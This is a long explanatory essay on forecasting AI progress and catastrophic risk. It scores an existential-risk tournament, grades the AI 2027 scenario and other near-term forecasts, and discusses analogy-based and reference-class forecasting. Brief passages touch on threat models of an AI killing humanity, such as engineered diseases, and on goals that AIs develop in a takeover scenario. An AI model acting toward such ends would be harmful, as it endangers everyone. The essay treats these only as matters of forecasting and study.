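| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

For 2100, the experts' estimates were about six times as high as the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. The superforecasters still expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the experts.

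The experts were gloomier about only some risks. Both groups put extinction from asteroids and other natural causes at about 0.004% by 2100. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that they also gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, such as on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but they disagreed about things that had never happened.

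The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This may be because some participants are optimists and others pessimists. But people who expect AI to make biological weapons easier to build would also give high estimates for both AI and biological risks, even if they aren't pessimists.

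A separate survey gives reason to doubt the absolute size of such numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed them a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities, and the median fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people again picked the lowest number shown. They apparently meant "very unlikely" rather than any particular number.

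The tournament's participants were probably less suggestible. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, and most of the experts had thought about these risks before. But as of 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with either group. Even a much smaller effect could matter when the estimates in dispute are 0.38% and 3%.

### Four months without agreement

At the first stage, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

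Even this modest change is hard to interpret, because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger considers this a big problem for measuring how far people changed their minds. The institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In favour of the second explanation, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

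The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will be harmless for a decade and very dangerous afterwards would produce the same pattern. The overestimate of other people's worry is stronger evidence, because the organisers could check that it was wrong.

The debate was also uneven. Karger read exchanges in which an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. Neither made any progress after that. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought that 59 questions were too many for the discussion to cover well. He also did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with. Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject in the meantime.

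Better discussion probably would not have helped much, since the institute later had a smaller group focus only on AI, and that group hardly converged either.

### Scoring the first 38 questions

The institute counts 172 questions in the tournament, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

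| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

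Both groups expected much less than happened. If the Olympiad result (on which Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also made forecasts) is scored as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%.

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would make the whole set about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts, but only if the results were independent. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the experts' real advantage is closer to the ratio for a single outcome than to 65.

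The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, which is 60 times the actual amount.

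In these examples, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. Someone might have concluded from the AI questions alone that forecasters always underestimate technological progress, or from hydrogen alone that they always overestimate it.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the difference between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

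The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. Combining forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the midpoint of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the midpoint scores 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the midpoint beats the average in both cases, though it can't correct an error that everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

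Individual participants, however, did not beat the simple methods of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The participants' median forecasts may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but they did not beat extending the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. This is a good reason to check the trend before trusting anyone's judgement about the next three years. It is a weaker reason to forecast AGI from trends, because someone first has to decide which trend leads to AGI, and Moravec got that decision wrong.

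### Whether accuracy carries over to extinction

The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate participants had also been the most worried, that would have been a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously.

Karger had said in 2024 that the outcomes would do little to show which group was more accurate, because the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had made similar short-term forecasts. He compared this to standing near the start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where the two still look alike.

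The sample is also small, which could hide a real relationship. With all 169 people, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.15 and 0.15. For the 30 or so AI experts, the range is about −0.36 to 0.36, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship among them.

The scores are also a noisy measure of skill, because there were only 38 questions and many of them overlapped. Suppose the correlation between skill and worry about AI is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation between scores and worry is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15, which is at the edge of what a sample of 169 people could detect.

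Mixing subjects could weaken it further. A participant who expected rapid progress in every technology would have scored well on the AI questions and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, so their total would have been unremarkable. A score for the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk but would rest on even fewer questions.

The range of skill was also narrow, since the institute had recruited people for their accuracy or their expertise. A narrow range can hide a relationship between skill and forecasts, but adding less skilled people does not reveal an obvious one. The public did much worse on the short-range questions, and their first answer on extinction from AI, 2%, fell between those of the two recruited groups.

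*Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* cites a literature review by Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that short-range skill does not carry over, and is better described as a failure to find evidence that it does.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, may be only weak evidence for the lower estimates. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%, though the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who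 often discuss forecasts with one another.

### What the AI misses say about the risk

One response to the scores is to give the superforecasters' low estimates less weight. People took those estimates seriously largely because superforecasters had been accurate before, but on AI they were further off than the experts. According to McCluskey, many of them suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Reasoning from past cases, which had worked well for them on questions with plenty of data, worked poorly on language models and may also have made them too quick to dismiss a catastrophe with no precedent.

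A survey after the tournament gives some idea of how much faster progress should matter to them. It asked participants to assume that AGI, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, exists by 2070:

| Median estimate of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
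| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the earlier figures because only some participants answered this survey. Based on these medians, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate for 2100 more than fourfold. AGI in the 2030s would presumably raise it further, since it would leave less time to prepare and more years before 2100 for something to go wrong.

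The other response is that the misses are weak evidence about extinction, because the two groups disagree mainly about what AGI would do. The survey supports this too, since most of the gap between their estimates remained when both groups assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it.

The arguments in the tournament fit this reading, since an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics has little bearing on most of them. Sceptics wrote that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places an AI would have little reason to reach, and that people would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI could use engineered diseases or technologies nobody has invented yet, and might need to succeed only once.

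Alexander made a similar point in 2023, when some forecasts had already proved wrong. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the tournament. If the superforecasters had raised theirs in proportion, it would have gone from 2.13% to about 5%. Alexander doubted that they would raise it even that much, because most participants had already expected AGI by 2100.

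These numbers favor the second reading, but it still implies a higher estimate than the superforecasters gave. Their own answers imply that anyone who started from 0.38% and now expects AGI well before 2070 should be at 1% or somewhat higher. Reaching the experts' 6% also requires assuming that whatever led superforecasters to underestimate AI systems led them to underestimate what those systems might do. That is plausible, but none of the AI questions scored so far tests it. The experts' record gives little independent support for 6%, since they also thought an Olympiad gold by 2025 very unlikely.

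More of the questions will be resolved in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, that would be much stronger evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress than any single benchmark has been, but people could still disagree about whether AGI is likely to kill anyone.

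## AI 2027 and other forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Most of the tournament's questions about catastrophe will stay open for decades, but other forecasters have predicted AI's near-term progress in enough detail to check within months. The best-known example is the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes the following years almost month by month, with figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power.

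In the AI 2027 scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research itself. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, meaning it is far better than the best people at almost every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings, one in which companies keep racing and one in which they slow down.

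The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a similar scenario that correctly predicted $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. His earlier success makes the new scenario worth reading, but it is weak evidence for the later chapters because people tend to forget the scenarios that failed.

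The *AI 2027* team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which small groups act out the development of AGI, and on comments from more than 100 people. For the dates, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* used two methods. One extended the trend in time horizons. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks and how much longer it would take to progress to real programming work.

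The exercises start at April 2027 in the story. AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains that this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments would consider extreme moves after it. All the predictions graded so far are about earlier dates.

### The most likely year and the median

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI (the mode). Their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, was later, because AGI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much sooner than 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the authors, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Someone with those beliefs can write a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027 and still think it will probably arrive later.

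Choosing the most likely next event at every step can also make a story too fast. Suppose AGI requires three steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. If every step takes its most likely time, the total is 18 months, but the chance of that is 0.6³, or 22%. The chance of exactly one delay is 43%, so the most likely total is 30 months.

The scenario's details add to the problem. Eli Lifland, another author, recalls in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs develop in the story. Any specific goal would have been unlikely, but they had to choose one.

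### Grading the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with actual events using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario has valuations reaching $500 billion two months later, but OpenAI took about six months to get there, a pace of about a third.

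In February 2026, overall progress was at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the period would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the period later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

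The results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a month's revenue times 12) reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a forecast of 85%. Time horizons grew as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but only 66% as fast as in a curve they had published by mistake.

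The average also depends on how one weights the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, but a simple mean of all the predictions would have given 75%. Every category counts towards the total, although some matter much more to the story. The speed-up that AI gives to AI research drives everything that happens in 2027, and it was well behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up.

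A note from July 2026 raised the overall figure to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the later range is not strictly comparable with the first grade. Their worst miss was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they used. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign of it.

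### Dates that moved both ways

The scenario has not changed since April 2025, but its authors have revised their forecasts. The table gives median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
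|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of the world. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), following The Guardian, said that he now expected AI to program on its own in the early 2030s rather than in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, objected that such articles compared the old modal year with the output of a new model. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

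Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved the dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing new measurements of time horizons and the sudden popularity of programming agents. Kokotajlo was also impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He cut his estimate of the time horizon needed to fully automate programming from three years of work to one.

Forecasts should change with new evidence, but changes this frequent show that any of these dates should come with wide margins. A reader would have planned for noticeably different futures depending on whether they used Kokotajlo's median from April 2025, January 2026 or April 2026.

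### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

A scenario by five people may reflect their particular views. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked a larger group to forecast 2025, and 421 people answered. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year:

| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
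|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
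| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, with some too high and others too low. On Cybench, some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous.

The revenue forecast was only about half the true figure. The survey had supplied a baseline from August 2024, which was out of date by December, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct baseline gives $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains only a small part of the error.

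Respondents overestimated public concern, by contrast, expecting about three times as much as there was. Some expected fears about jobs and safety to push it above 5%. *AI 2027* also overestimated it, which suggests that people who spend a lot of time thinking about AI overestimate how much other people think about it.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70 to 87% of these ranges contained it, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents were therefore fairly realistic about how uncertain benchmark scores were, but overconfident about revenue.

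The forecasters did less well on risk. Their median estimate of the chance that OpenAI would raise its own danger rating for its models was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time, and most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many forecasters had not expected AI to give much help to people without expertise.

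### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public has been much too cautious about hard technical benchmarks. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score came from 15 problems, so each one was worth almost seven points. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025.

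FrontierMath scores also rose faster than forecast. Todd, who sits on the panel, forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the other members. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd attributes part of the error to misreading the scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise very quickly.

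In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what the 80% time horizon on software tasks would be at the end of the year, as measured by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which seemed on track in October.

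The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the same measure would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began, so it had to double about 2.4 times to reach eight. Even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in 17 months, by September 2027. The median expert's answer therefore implied a sharp slowdown.

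The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. Since 2025, the panel's experts have nevertheless come to see AI as more important relative to past technologies.

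### Company leaders

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total was $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* was too low, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

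Company leaders were the main group to expect progress too soon. Todd finds that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Six months later, AI was writing well under 90% of code across the software industry, although Amodei had not specified whose code he meant.

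Some of their larger predictions are still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that Anthropic's date for "powerful AI" was probably too early. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and has said the company may completely fail to meet it.

When *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If AGI also took one to three times as long as they said, it would arrive between 2030 and 2040. This correction is useful, but it rests on predictions about products the companies were already building. Leaders have less inside knowledge of what AGI will require, and they benefit from sounding confident to investors.

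### Whether a speed-up lasts

Many of these errors come from the choice between extending the recent trend and extending the longer, slower one. Suppose that the 80% time horizon starts at 3.1 hours in May 2026, that a work-year is 2,000 hours, and that programming becomes fully automated at one of the two horizons Kokotajlo has used:

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
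|---|---|---|
| One work-year | Late 2031 | Mid-2029 |
| Three work-years | Late 2032 | Early 2030 |

Tripling the required horizon delays the forecast date by a year at most, while choosing the slower trend delays it by more than two. Over two years, the horizon grows 64-fold if it doubles every four months and 11-fold if it doubles every seven. Averaging the two doubling times to five and a half months gives 21-fold growth, which is far from both. It is more informative to give each trend a probability and report both results.

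The doublings may also get shorter as AI helps to build better AI. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a one-year horizon arrives in mid-2028. The horizon would become infinite 40 months after the first doubling began, which shows how fragile such curves are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead call the disagreement over the curve's shape a huge weakness of the method. They are also unsure which horizon, if any, would mean that programming no longer needs people.

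They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was twofold, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the speed-up would be 20-fold when people are no longer needed. On these estimates, the gain needs 4.2 doublings to grow from 1 to 19, which would take until May 2028.

This method makes the end point clearer, but not the starting point. In one study, METR measured a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it thought was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a speed-up of about four times. Starting at 1.2 moves the forecast date to May 2029, and starting at 4 moves it to September 2027.

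In November 2026 METR published an assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

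In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Of the scenario's predictions, this one had previously been the furthest behind schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

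They used several methods and reached similar dates, mostly between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods start from the same report or from Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the direction is right but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

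There is also evidence that everyday work has not sped up as much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of real tasks AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or the METR trend implied. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so both findings could be right. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds time horizons about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy to check, but two or three times shorter than METR's on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies. How soon AI can replace researchers depends on how much of their work resembles those internal tasks.

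Companies' combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold each year, while another earns $2 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, though neither company's growth has sped up. This kind of acceleration ends once the faster-growing company accounts for nearly all of the total, or sooner if that company's growth slows.

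The new forecasts for 2027 may be impossible to score. Since August, the forecasters have predicted what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible, and they are also calling for a pause. If companies or governments slow down and the automated researcher does not appear, its absence will not show whether the forecast was right.

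## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Forecasters without a trend they trust often look for a similar earlier case, and many stop once they find one that supports what they already think. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales. The agency considered no other cases, although Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

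In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Their 2004 working paper contains the refinery story and the detailed results.

### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real disputes, disguising them where necessary so that experts would not recognise them. In one, two neighbouring countries had moved troops to their common border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the other's new dam. The researchers recruited the experts by email and gave them three to six possible outcomes to choose from.

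Some experts simply picked an outcome. The others used "structured analogies". They listed as many similar cases as they could, noted the similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert had predicted something else.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
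|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile telecoms takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Supermarket sales deal | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dispute over the dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

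The averages are based on 106 unaided forecasts and 97 from structured analogies. Unaided experts did little better than chance. Structured analogies helped in seven of the eight conflicts, but the forecasts made with them were still wrong more than half the time.

Experts who thought of only one analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more. Accuracy reached 60% when an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80%. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest, which suggests that knowing particular cases mattered more than knowing the field.

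The comparison between the groups is imperfect because Green and Armstrong did not assign people at random. Also, 44 of the "unaided" forecasts came from experts who had received the instructions for structured analogies but could not think of any. These were the only unaided forecasts for the takeover and the dam dispute, so those two rows compare experts who knew a similar case with experts who did not. On the other six conflicts, counting these experts with the group that received the instructions gives that group an accuracy of about 43%, against 32% for people who never received them, so most of the gain remains.

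The fixed rule seems to have helped too. In 22 cases, experts listed analogies but made a different prediction from the one the rule gave. The experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. But the choice of rule mattered, as four ways of combining all the analogies, such as taking the most common outcome, scored only 39 or 40%. Discussing the problem with colleagues made no difference.

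*Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) later found a smaller benefit. Structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4% over unaided judgement for events such as conflicts and epidemics. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that extra training in the method improved forecasters' performance. The evidence favours structured analogies, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

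### Large projects

Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view using a database of past cases rather than the few an expert can remember. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes it as placing a new project in the distribution of results from similar past projects. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years, so planners were evidently not learning from their errors.

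Planners can correct for this by adding a percentage to the budget. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gives Flyvbjerg's figures for rail. Adding 40% gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 68% cuts the chance of an overrun to 10%. A planner with an estimate of £1 billion would ask for £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion, depending on how much risk the government accepts.

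Britain made the method compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun was 5% for 39 projects approved after that, compared with 38% in an earlier review of 50 public projects. The aim was for 50% of the British projects to finish within budget, and 62% did. In the United States, where planners used a different method, the aim was 70%, and 53% of 68 projects finished within budget.

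The two British samples are not strictly comparable, since the earlier review covered public projects in general. Park also left out cancelled projects, which may have been among the worst. A larger budget is easier to keep to, so the method can make forecasts more accurate without making projects cheaper. The database corrected the average error but could not show which projects would go badly, and individual results still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

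Reference class forecasting can also predict how long a project will take. *Practical application and empirical evaluation of reference class forecasting for project management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it forecast both cost and time better than two common alternatives, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 studies and found a mostly positive but mixed record. In a study of 57 hydroelectric projects, the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. A long case study of a large Danish project found no improvement in the estimates.

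### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Most forecasters of new technologies lack a database like Flyvbjerg's, so they have to judge whether one or two past cases are relevant. Counting similarities is a poor way to do this. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. But those similarities are weak evidence that a planet can support life.

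The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains stricter conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966. The features the two cases share must be causally connected to the feature being predicted, and the known differences must not include anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a flowing fluid. Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike a flowing fluid, is not conserved.

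Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his argument was still good.

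Paul Bartha's 2010 version allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the predicted one, which may be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would break it.

These conditions can reverse a judgement based on overall similarity. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so they might also live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But because cold makes life harder, the analogy supports life on ancient Mars more strongly than life on Mars today.

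Green and Armstrong's experts rated overall similarity, which Bartha considers an unreliable guide. Rating only the causally relevant similarities might have worked better, but Green and Armstrong did not test this. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule for analogies can work, because each analogy depends on particular facts about the cases. Even a sound analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, without making it probable.

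### The reference class problem

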